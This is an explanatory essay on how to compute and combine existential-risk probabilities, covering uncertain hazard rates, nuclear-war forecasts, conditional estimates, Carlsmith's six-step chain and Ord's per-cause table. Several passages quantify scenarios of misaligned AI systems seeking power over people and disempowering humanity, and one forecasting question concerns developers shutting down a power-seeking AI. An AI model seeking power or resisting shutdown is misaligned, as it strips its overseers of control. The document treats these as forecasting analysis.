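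If belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3% a year, the average rate is 1.17%. A constant rate of 1.17% gives a 69% risk of war over a century, while averaging the risk across the range gives 61%. Over five centuries, the chance of avoiding war is 0.3% at the constant rate and 4.3% when averaged across the range. Hellman's conclusion that the risk is unacceptable still clearly holds after this correction, but the correction makes a large difference to forecasts over many centuries.

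80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* collects annual estimates from several sources and pairs each with a probability by 2100, assuming a constant rate. The sources include the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2005 survey of experts by Senator Richard Lugar's office, the forecasting company Good Judgment, Metaculus, and the 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks. The last column here shows each probability recalculated with a gamma shape of 1.

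| Event and source | Per year | By 2100, constant rate | By 2100, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people (tournament superforecasters, 2022) | 0.54% | 33% | 29% |
| The same (tournament experts, 2022) | 0.61% | 37% | 32% |
| Nuclear attack (Lugar, 2005) | 2.21% | 82% | 63% |
| Nuclear war (Hellman, 2021) | 1.00% | 53% | 43% |
| State detonation with at least one death (Good Judgment, 2018) | 0.40% | 26% | 23% |
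| Detonation as an act of war (Metaculus, 2024) | 0.92% | 50% | 41% |
| Nuclear exchange (Metaculus, 2024) | 0.28% | 19% | 17% |
| Nuclear war killing at least 1 million (2008 survey) | 0.39% | 26% | 23% |

Nuclear war is more likely than not by 2100 in the Hellman row and, barely, in one of the Metaculus rows, but only if the rate is assumed to be constant. The low estimates hardly change without that assumption. None of these is an estimate of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%, and the existential risk from one at around 0.01%.

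The physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, gave a higher estimate in a lecture in March 2026, saying that the risk of nuclear war had risen from 1% to about 2% a year. According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, he concluded that "the half-life of humanity is currently around 35 years", which the magazine took to mean an even chance of extinction by then. Treating the risk of war as a risk of extinction assumes that any nuclear war would kill everyone. In an interview quoted in NDTV's *David Gross warns of a 35-year existential threat due to nuclear war*, Gross said 2% was "not a rigorous estimate" and described 35 years as the expected lifetime. At a constant 2% a year, the median wait for a war is about 35 years, and the expected (mean) wait is 50.

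Using a half-life also assumes that the rate is known. If the annual rate has a gamma distribution with a mean of 2% and a shape of 1, the median wait for a catastrophe is 50 years, and after 50 years without one, the median remaining wait is 100 years. Even so, the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings gave civilization a half-life of 34 years when announcing a warning by Gross and two other laureates in July 2026.

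Similar extrapolations are common. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* says that at 5% a year, the use of nuclear weapons is almost certain by the end of the century. This is right if the rate is known to be 5%, but if the rate is uncertain, with a shape of 1, there is about a 20% chance of avoiding nuclear use. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) shared a chart of such totals by the researcher Max Roser and warned readers not to treat them as exact, partly because they assume that events are independent.

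*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states more carefully that even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, provided that the likelihood is "nondecreasing". A constant true rate above zero meets this condition, but a forecaster's expected rate doesn't if she is unsure of the true rate. In the two-rate example, her cumulative probability of catastrophe never rises above 50%.

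### Weitzman's proof

The same problem arises in economic discounting. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that a planner who doesn't know which interest rate will apply in the distant future should average the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves. A hazard rate h and a discount rate h both produce the factor e^(−ht), so his proof applies directly to hazard rates.

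At time t, the effective rate is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its initial probability multiplied by e^(−ht), where h is that rate. This factor shrinks fastest for high rates, so nearly all the weight is eventually on the lowest rate. If a hazard is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 5% a year, the effective rate starts at 2%, falls to 0.38% after 100 years and 0.11% after 500, and approaches 0.1%.

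Weitzman also showed that if each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the current variance of the rates. With a mean and standard deviation of 1% a year, the variance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the effective rate drops by 0.01 percentage points in the first year. If the forecaster is certain of the rate, the variance is zero and the effective rate stays constant.

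Economists have disputed whether the average discount factor is the right criterion, because judging projects by their expected value at the end date instead of the start makes the effective rate rise. This objection doesn't apply to survival, because the chance of surviving a century is the average of the chances under each possible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is.

In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman used the opinions of 2,160 economists to show that the effective discount rate declines significantly over time even if every economist believes in a constant rate. The same happens with a panel of risk forecasters. If one expert gives 0.1% a year and another 1.9%, the mean is 1%, which compounds to 63% over a century. But the two rates compound separately to 9.5% and 85%, which average 47%. Someone who trusts the experts equally should use 47%, and so should convert each annual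 rate to a century probability before averaging.

### Laplace's rule and the Lindy effect

All these calculations need a starting belief about the rate. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one in the early nineteenth century, and Ord's paper *The Lindy Effect* (2023) explains it with an urn containing an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If every proportion is equally plausible at first, and n draws with replacement have all been white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2).

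About 71 years have passed without a nuclear war between nuclear powers, counting from 1955 as Hellman does. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/73, or 1.4%, for the next year. It gives 58% for the next hundred years, while compounding a constant 1.4% a year gives about 75%.

The agreement with Hellman's 1% is not independent support for it. Laplace's rule uses only the length of the record and a starting belief that few people would accept, since with no record it puts the chance of war in the first year at one half. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* uses Laplace's own example to show that the rule ignores other evidence. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day, but anyone who knows why it rises has much better evidence than the count.

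The rule also gives different answers in different units of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) set out to correct this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If a hazard has existed for one year without incident, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 33% counting in years, 48% counting in months, and almost 50% counting in days. In the continuous version, the chance of an event in the next m years after n quiet ones is m/(m + n). This is the gamma mixture with a = 1 and b = n, and Gott reached the same rule by a different argument. The choice of unit hardly matters for a long record. After 71 years of peace, counting in years and using the continuous version both give 1.4% for the next year.

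The *Lindy effect* is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures ahead of them. Ord shows that it can arise even if things don't grow more robust with age, which is a common explanation for it. If the rate is constant but unknown, and every value from zero to some maximum starts out equally plausible, the expected rate after surviving a long time t approaches 1/t. Survival is evidence that the rate was low all along, so the estimate falls even though the rate itself doesn't change.

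The effect can outweigh a worsening hazard. If the true rate rises linearly from zero, and only its slope is uncertain in the same way, the expected rate still falls towards 2/t. But Ord finds that exponential growth in the true rate overwhelms the effect, and that a known minimum rate makes it fade, because survival cannot bring the expected rate below that minimum.

A falling expected rate therefore has two possible explanations, and data from many different cases may not distinguish them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives an example. Analysts had found that AI agents appear less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on, but mixing tasks with different constant failure rates would produce the same pattern. Running the same task repeatedly can separate the two explanations, but we can't rerun human history, so the ambiguity remains for existential risk.

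In the tournament forecasts, the AI experts' implied yearly rate fell by just under 30% after 2050. They might expect the danger to subside, or the fall might only reflect uncertainty about a constant level of danger. Such uncertainty can't explain the superforecasters' rising rate, because mixing constant rates can only make the expected rate fall over time.

### From a century figure back to next year

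The reverse calculation starts from a cumulative risk C over t years and an assumed shape a. Solving the gamma formula for b gives

b = t / ((1 − C)^(−1/a) − 1)

and the probability for the first year is then 1 − (b/(b + 1))^a. These are the results for three different risks over a century:

| Assumed spread | Century risk of 1 in 6 | Century risk of 50% | Century risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (known rate) | 0.18% | 0.69% | 2.3% |
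| a = 3 | 0.19% | 0.78% | 3.4% |
| a = 1 | 0.20% | 0.99% | 8.3% |
| a = 0.5 | 0.22% | 1.5% | 29% |

For a given probability over the century, uncertainty about the rate puts more of the risk into the early years, so the first-year probability is higher than the constant-rate formula gives. If the century probability is 1 in 6, the difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes. If it is 90%, the first-year probability depends almost entirely on the assumed spread of rates, and a yearly rate derived from such a forecast is of little use unless the forecaster has also described her uncertainty.

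More lopsided beliefs about the rate can change the estimate for next year even when the risk over the century is 1 in 6. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that the rate is 20% a year, and otherwise no risk, also puts the century's risk at about 1 in 6. But she puts next year's risk at 3.3%, about 18 times what a known constant rate would give.

One way to find the spread is to ask the forecaster what annual risk she would give after a long quiet period. If she gives 1% now and would give 0.8% after fifty years of peace, then b/(b + 50) is 0.8, so b is 200, a is 2, and her century risk is 56%. If she would still give 1%, she is treating the rate as known, and her century risk is 63%. Her 1% presumably already takes into account the peace since 1955, so updating it for that peace would count the same evidence twice.

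### When quiet years are not evidence

The method assumes that past and future years share the same unknown rate. If Gross is right that the danger has doubled because treaties expired, the decades under those treaties are weaker evidence about the years ahead, and b should be smaller than the full length of the record. A forecaster who expects the danger to keep rising needs to model that rise, because a mixture of constant rates will predict a decline.

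Step risks also need different treatment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, attaches such a risk to each unit of capability gained rather than to each month. If ten years pass without anyone building a dangerous system, that is some evidence about when one will arrive, but almost none about whether people will survive it. Since AI accounts for most of Ord's 1 in 6, fitting a gamma mixture to his total would wrongly count those years as evidence that the risk is lower.

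## Conditional and unconditional estimates

The risk from a future technology depends on whether anyone builds it and how dangerous it would be. A forecaster who puts the risk from advanced AI at 10% might mean 10% if someone builds it, which is a conditional estimate, or 10% after allowing for the chance that nobody does, which is an unconditional estimate.

The law of total probability connects them. If X is the catastrophe and A is the condition, then

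P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A happens. Suppose advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving this century, and the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes is 10% if it arrives and 5% if it doesn't. Of 1,000 worlds, 600 get advanced AI and 60 of those are lost, while 20 of the other 400 are lost. The unconditional risk is therefore 8%.

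People often leave out the second term, which is safe only if the catastrophe can't happen without the condition, as when X is a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. In that case, the conditional risk is P(X) divided by P(A).

### If a technology arrives by a certain date

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI able to beat top human experts at nearly every task carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. She expects any catastrophe to follow soon after it arrives, and thinks weaker systems carry no such risk. The table shows what happens to her estimates if she changes her mind only about the arrival date:

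| | Chance of arrival, late dates | Risk | Chance of arrival, early dates | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5% | 0.5% | 70% | 7% |
| By 2050 | 40% | 4% | 90% | 9% |
| By 2100 | 80% | 8% | 95% | 9.5% |

Her estimate of the risk by 2030 rises fourteenfold, but her estimate of the risk by 2100 rises by less than a fifth. An estimate with a near deadline therefore depends mostly on when the technology is forecast to arrive, and it goes out of date as quickly as that forecast does.

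Forecasts of AI's arrival have gone out of date quickly in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that early in the year Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for AI that an AI company would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and that they gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If the risk conditional on arrival is 10%, these forecasts imply a 3.5–6.5% risk from systems arriving before 2028 alone.

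Holding the conditional risk fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but that risk may depend on when the system arrives. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, which would mean making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Anyone who agrees, and thinks more time would help, should raise the conditional risk along with the chance of early arrival.

The group's dates are also conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the unconditional chance is 40%.

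A median date for an event may assume that the event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives superforecasters' median year for one AI milestone as 2047 if it happens at all, which they thought 80% likely. Their forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2047, not 50%. The experts on the same panel gave a similar overall probability and, on the same assumption, a 25% chance by 2039, or roughly 20% unconditionally. If the risk conditional on reaching the milestone were 10%, the experts' dates would imply a risk of about 2% by 2039.

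If the catastrophe could come years after the technology, the unconditional estimate is a sum over the possible arrival years. Each year contributes the chance of arrival in that year multiplied by the chance that catastrophe follows before the deadline. If half of the 10% risk falls in the first three years, a system that arrives at the end of 2027 carries a 5% risk of catastrophe by the end of 2030.

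### If a triggering event occurs

Forecasters sometimes give the probability of a disaster and the probability of extinction from it, but not the probability of extinction if the disaster happens. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) calculates this conditional probability for engineered pandemics, using the median forecasts of superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

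Clancy first needed an annual extinction risk for the period after biotechnology lets small groups make far deadlier viruses than they can now. The experts gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Clancy raised this to 1.43%, the chance if nothing else ends or transforms civilization first. He assumed nobody could make such a pathogen before 2037, so all the risk falls in the 63 years from then to 2100. The chance of surviving all 63 years is 98.57%. Its 63rd root is the yearly chance of survival, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.0229%, or about 1 in 4,400.

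From the forecasts for 2030 and 2050, he estimated that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity would be 0.58% in the dangerous period. Any pathogen that causes extinction also kills more than 1% of people, so dividing the first rate by the second gives the chance of extinction given a pandemic:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the dangerous period | 2038 | 2037 |
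| Extinction from an engineered pandemic, per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Engineered pandemic killing over 1%, per year | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Extinction, given such a pandemic | 0.2% | 3.9% |

The experts' estimate of annual extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how deadly a pandemic would be. The two groups differ by a factor of about 7 on how often such pandemics would occur and about 20 on the chance that one would kill everyone.

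The 3.9% figure probably understates what the experts believed. Clancy gives the annual pandemic rate as 0.53% in his text but 0.58% in his table. His formula produces 0.53%, which would make the answer 4.3%. A larger problem is that he applies the high rate until 2100, although the experts' forecasts imply that it falls to about 0.13% a year after 2050. At 0.58% a year, the chance of a pandemic between 2037 and 2100 would be 31%, about twice the chance in the experts' adjusted forecast for the whole period from 2023.

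Dividing the experts' extinction forecast for 2100 by their pandemic forecast avoids this problem. They gave 1% for extinction and 10.25% for a pandemic killing more than 1% of people, so the probability of extinction given such a pandemic is about 10%. For the superforecasters, the same division gives 0.25%, close to Clancy's 0.2%. He kept the high pandemic rate to avoid understating the dangers of science, but a higher rate lowers the estimated chance that each pandemic ends in extinction. It doesn't change his annual extinction risk.

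### If nothing else happens first

A hazard rate is conditional on the world having survived so far, but a forecast for 2100 usually isn't. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2030s should give a low probability of a pandemic by 2100, even if she thinks pandemics are very dangerous. Clancy gives an extreme example, in which a forecaster is certain that a pandemic will strike in any year the world stays as it is, but thinks there is a 90% chance each year that the world will change. She would forecast only a 10% chance of a pandemic next year.

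To remove this effect, Clancy estimated the chance that the world leaves its present course before 2100. For the experts, he added 5.1% for extinction from other causes to 25% for a transformation by AI. The 25% is the probability that the tournament's AI experts, a different group, gave to the world economy growing by more than 15% in at least one year. That leaves about a 70% chance that the world stays on course. Dividing the experts' 10.25% probability of an engineered pandemic by this chance raises it to 14.62%, and the same division raises their 1% for extinction to 1.43%. The superforecasters thought a transformation much less likely, so their pandemic forecast rises only from 4% to 4.16%.

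The adjustment is too large, because it assumes that a world that leaves its present course before 2100 never has a pandemic. A world that AI transforms in 2090 could have had one in 2060. If the rates of pandemics and of leaving the present course are both constant, counting pandemics that happen first gives about 12% instead of 14.62%. It is also doubtful that a world transformed by AI would be free of engineered pandemics. If they were just as likely there, the AI part of the adjustment would be unnecessary. Clancy describes the adjustment as conservative, since a higher pandemic risk weakens his case for faster science.

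### If policy stays the same

Ord's 1 in 6 allows for a serious response to the risks, while his 1 in 3 assumes that humanity mostly ignores them. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a serious response and none, and q is the probability of a response. Then

1/6 = q × (risk with a response) + (1 − q) × 1/3

Ord's two figures imply that a response is at least 50% likely, because the risk with a response can't be negative. If a response is 60% likely, the risk with a response is 5.6%, and if it is 80% likely, the risk with a response is 12.5%. The two figures alone are therefore not enough to work out how much a response would reduce the risk.

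A forecast that includes the response also can't show whether the response is needed. Suppose one hazard carries a 30% risk if people ignore it and 1% if they respond, and a forecaster is 95% sure they will respond. Her unconditional estimate is 2.45%. A second hazard might carry a 2.45% risk whatever anyone does. A government that saw only the two unconditional estimates would treat the hazards alike. If it decided that 2.45% was too low to justify acting on the first hazard, that hazard's risk would rise to 30%.

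The same ambiguity can make disagreements between forecasters hard to interpret. One who says 2% and another who says 20% may agree entirely about the danger but disagree about whether governments will act. Asking both to estimate the risk if governments do not act would show whether this is the case.

Forecasts that assume inaction are better suited to arguing for action. Lifland and colleagues, whose dates assume no substantial slowdown, use them to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A successful pause would delay the technology without proving their forecast wrong. But inaction is hard to define over a long period. Over a century, "business as usual" could mean no new laws, or include the laws that governments would usually pass after a disaster that killed a million people. A forecaster who assumes no new laws may be estimating the risk in a future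 that nobody expects.

Comparing the risk given a policy with the risk given no policy can also mislead, because governments are more likely to act when the danger is greater. Suppose half of possible worlds are dangerous, with a 20% risk that a response would cut to 10%. The other half are fairly safe, with a 1% risk that a response would cut to 0.5%. Governments respond in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 10% of the safe ones. The probability of catastrophe is then about 9% given a response and 2.9% given none, even though responding halves the risk in every world. Estimating a policy's effect requires comparing the risk with and without it in the same world.

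### Multiplying a chain of conditions

The best-known estimate to use a chain of conditions is by Joe Carlsmith, who was then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first made public in April 2021, he estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

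| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful, goal-directed AI systems becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
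| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is valid here because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying six unconditional forecasts would be wrong. If two events each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 45%, not 25%.

Carlsmith noted that his total was specific to 2070 and would be higher for a later date or if sufficiently advanced systems were certain to exist. Treating the first step as certain raises the product to 7.9%. Anyone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' dates should use a figure close to that, even if they agree with Carlsmith about everything else.

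Small changes to several steps make a large difference to the product. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points raises the product from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own estimate later rose from 5% to more than 10%, according to a May 2022 note in the abstract of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

#### Whether long chains make the total too low

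Some critics thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was low, partly because of how he had divided up the problem. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticises the report for framing the problem as what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what people must do to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. It predicts that this framing will push both Carlsmith and his readers towards lower estimates. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high.

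People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities is one reason a chain could cause this bias. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 90% can't get a total above 53% from six steps or 35% from ten, however strong the evidence is. She could make any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

Estimating the chance of survival first reverses the effect. Suppose survival requires developers to learn how to align advanced AI, every leading company to use the method, and nobody to deploy a dangerous system afterwards. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 34%, which leaves a 66% risk of catastrophe. Someone who gets a 5% risk from one chain and 66% from the other has contradicted herself. Working through both chains is a useful test of consistency, though it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

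A chained estimate can also be too low because it covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. The Alignment Newsletter calls the product a lower bound for the same reason. The product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and they are easy to dispute. The newsletter's writer, Rohin Shah, put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

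Adding routes can push the total too high. A forecaster who lists twenty independent routes to catastrophe, and is unwilling to give any of them less than 1%, gets a total of at least 18%. The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes a long chain of conditional steps look too unlikely, because she also avoids probabilities near 100%.

#### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Suppose a chain has six steps, and a forecaster thinks the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%.

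If her uncertainty about each step is independent of her uncertainty about the others, 1.6% is the right total, although about two-thirds of the possible combinations give less than that and the median is 0.4%. A few combinations with mostly high values, the highest giving 26%, pull up the average. The average is still her probability of catastrophe, because each combination counts in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. Reporting the median as the risk would understate it by a factor of about four.

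If the uncertainties about the steps are related, multiplying the average probabilities gives the wrong overall probability. In an extreme case, either all six steps have a probability of 80% or all six have 20%, and the two cases are equally likely. The product is 26% in the first case and almost zero in the second, so the average is 13%, about eight times the 1.6% from multiplying the averages. AI estimates probably have some of this dependence, because if aligning AI turns out to be harder than expected, misaligned systems may be both more common and harder to correct. A forecaster can allow for this by calculating the product under each view she finds plausible, then averaging the products.

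### Finding the conditions that matter most

Carlsmith chose his six steps himself. Another approach is to ask many people which events would change their estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute, with estimates of the probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for a probability of extinction from AI, then for earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would signal greater danger. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and their estimates helped the researchers choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then spent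 around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, who had less time, answered three or six questions each.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The survey checked these answers against the law of total probability and prompted participants to revise any that failed. For example, if someone puts extinction at 1% and an event at 10%, her probability of extinction given the event can't be more than 10%, because a higher figure would make the event and extinction together more likely than extinction overall.

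McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would be expected to remove. An event that would greatly change a forecast still scores low if it is very unlikely to happen. These are some of the highest-scoring questions:

| Event | Group | Chance of event | Average change in extinction risk | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
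| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response is ineffective | Superforecasters | 6% | × 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Superforecasters | 16% | × 13 | 3.6% |
| The same | Experts | 37% | × 1.9 | 1.3% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 | Experts | 46% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |
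| Heavy investment in AI but poor progress on safety by 2070 | Experts | 19% | × 4.2 | 10.2% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power by 2050 | Experts | 54% | × 1.4 | 3.0% |

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see AI cause concrete harm before becoming much more worried, while the experts gave more weight to whether anyone had solved alignment. The samples are too small to conclude much more, and none of the differences between questions' scores within either group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

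One superforecaster accounts for nearly all of the thirteenfold change in the second row. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the forecaster's 0.1% estimate came from futures that included the event. On average, the other seven would hardly have changed their estimates.

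The question about aligned AGI shows again that a condition can be evidence of something else. When asked to assume that aligned AGI would not exist by 2070, experts became more worried on average, but superforecasters lowered their estimates by about a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that nobody would have built AGI of any kind.

Seven of the superforecasters also gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four events. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% if AI caused mass deaths without an effective response and experts also judged that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible and cheap to make. They gave that pair of events a 2.8% chance, so the pair accounts for about a fifth of their total risk estimate. They put the risk at about 10% if all four events happened and about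 0.3% if none did.

The average of 0.94% was well above the 0.25% that the superforecasters had given in July 2023. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates by the second survey, in early 2024. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or working through the scenarios, may have changed their minds.

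## Combining separate hazards into a total

Most researchers study one hazard at a time, so anyone who wants a total existential risk usually has to build it from separate estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and so on. There are five steps:

1. List the hazards so that each route to catastrophe appears exactly once.
2. Convert every estimate to the same period and the same outcome.
3. Decide how the hazards depend on each other.
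4. Combine the estimates on that assumption.
5. Add an allowance for hazards that nobody has listed.

Suppose a list gives one hazard a probability of 0.02% a year, another 3% by the end of 2100, and a third 1 in 1 million per century. At constant rates, these come to 2.0%, 4.0% and 0.0001% over the next hundred years. Converting the time periods is not enough if the estimates also cover different outcomes. A probability of nuclear war, for example, has to be multiplied by the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe before it can be included in a total for existential catastrophe.

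### The formula and its bounds

Suppose hazard A carries a 10% risk over the century and hazard B a 5% risk. Of 1,000 worlds, A would end 100 and B would end 50. The total lost depends on how much these groups overlap. It is 150 if they don't overlap and 100 if all of B's worlds are also among A's. If the hazards are independent, B would strike 5% of A's 100 worlds, so five worlds would be in both groups and the total would be 145.

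The same reasoning works for any number of hazards with risks r₁, r₂, … rₖ:

largest single risk ≤ total ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

The total can't be lower than the largest risk, because that hazard would end that many worlds by itself. It can't be higher than the sum, because the sum counts every lost world at least once. For independent hazards, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate survival chances, so

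total = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₖ)

The bounds are far apart when a list contains many risks of similar size. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on computer security, gives the example of fifteen flaws in one piece of software, each with a 2% chance of being exploited. These probabilities sum to 30%, but the chance of at least one exploit is 26% if the flaws are independent and only 2% if either all of them are exploited or none are.

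Existential hazards share causes too, such as poor cooperation between governments, but when there are only a few hazards, a shared cause must have a strong effect to change the total much. Suppose two hazards each carry a 2% risk in well-governed worlds and an 18% risk in badly governed ones, and the two kinds of world are equally likely. Each hazard's average risk is 10%, and the total is 18.4%, compared with 19% if the hazards were independent. With ten such hazards, the total is 52%, compared with 65% if they were independent.

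Dependence between hazards can also raise the total towards the sum of the individual risks. A world government might make nuclear war less likely and permanent tyranny more likely, so that few possible futures would have a high risk of both.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected losses from separate hazards add up even if the hazards are dependent, as long as no loss is counted twice. If two hazards each have a 10% chance of killing a billion people, and would kill different people, the expected number of deaths is 200 million. But the chance that at least one of them occurs could be anything from 10% to 20%, so an expected loss can't replace the probability of a catastrophe.

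### Ord's estimates by cause

The best-known list is the table behind Ord's 1 in 6. These are his estimates of the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Percentage | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 18% |
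| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% | negligible |

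Ord also gives subtotals of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks and 1 in 6 for human-made ones. Adding these to the individual estimates in his table would count the same risks twice.

The entries sum to 19.0%. If the hazards are independent, the total is 17.8%. The total can't be lower than the 10% for AI, so any total between 10% and 19% is consistent with the entries. Ord's stated total of 1 in 6 is 16.7%. He may have allowed for some overlap, but rounding is enough to explain the difference, because 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6.

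The four largest entries make up 98% of the sum. Tripling the other seven would raise the independent total by only half a percentage point. Tripling the AI estimate alone would double the total to 36%, and cutting it to a third would lower the total to 12%. Since Ord says each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, the uncertainty about AI affects the total far more than the choice between adding and multiplying.

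The "unforeseen" and "other" categories together make up 28% of the sum, more than fifty times as much as nuclear war. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, "other" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. If those five risks add up to 1 in 50, at least one of them must be 1 in 250 or more, four times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. MichaelA, who wrote the post, was surprised by how high both estimates were and guessed that dystopia and nanotechnology account for most of "other". He also doubted that other environmental damage, which includes overpopulation, resource depletion and biodiversity loss, is as dangerous as nuclear war.

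### An allowance for unknown hazards

An estimate of natural risk based on how long humans have survived already covers unidentified natural hazards. There is no such survival record for human-made hazards, so any allowance for unidentified ones is a guess.

History suggests that the allowance for unknown hazards shouldn't be tiny. Someone listing threats to humanity in 1900 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI, which make up 71% of Ord's sum. But none of the three caused an existential catastrophe in the following century. An unknown hazard counts toward a total for the next hundred years only if it appears, becomes dangerous enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and does so within that time. Ord's 3.3% seems defensible on this basis, but so does 1%, which would lower his total to 16% if the hazards are independent.

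The allowance should also grow if the known entries might rest on mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Its test case is the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated one. This difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to run the accelerator, but it hardly changes a total that includes a 10% risk from AI.

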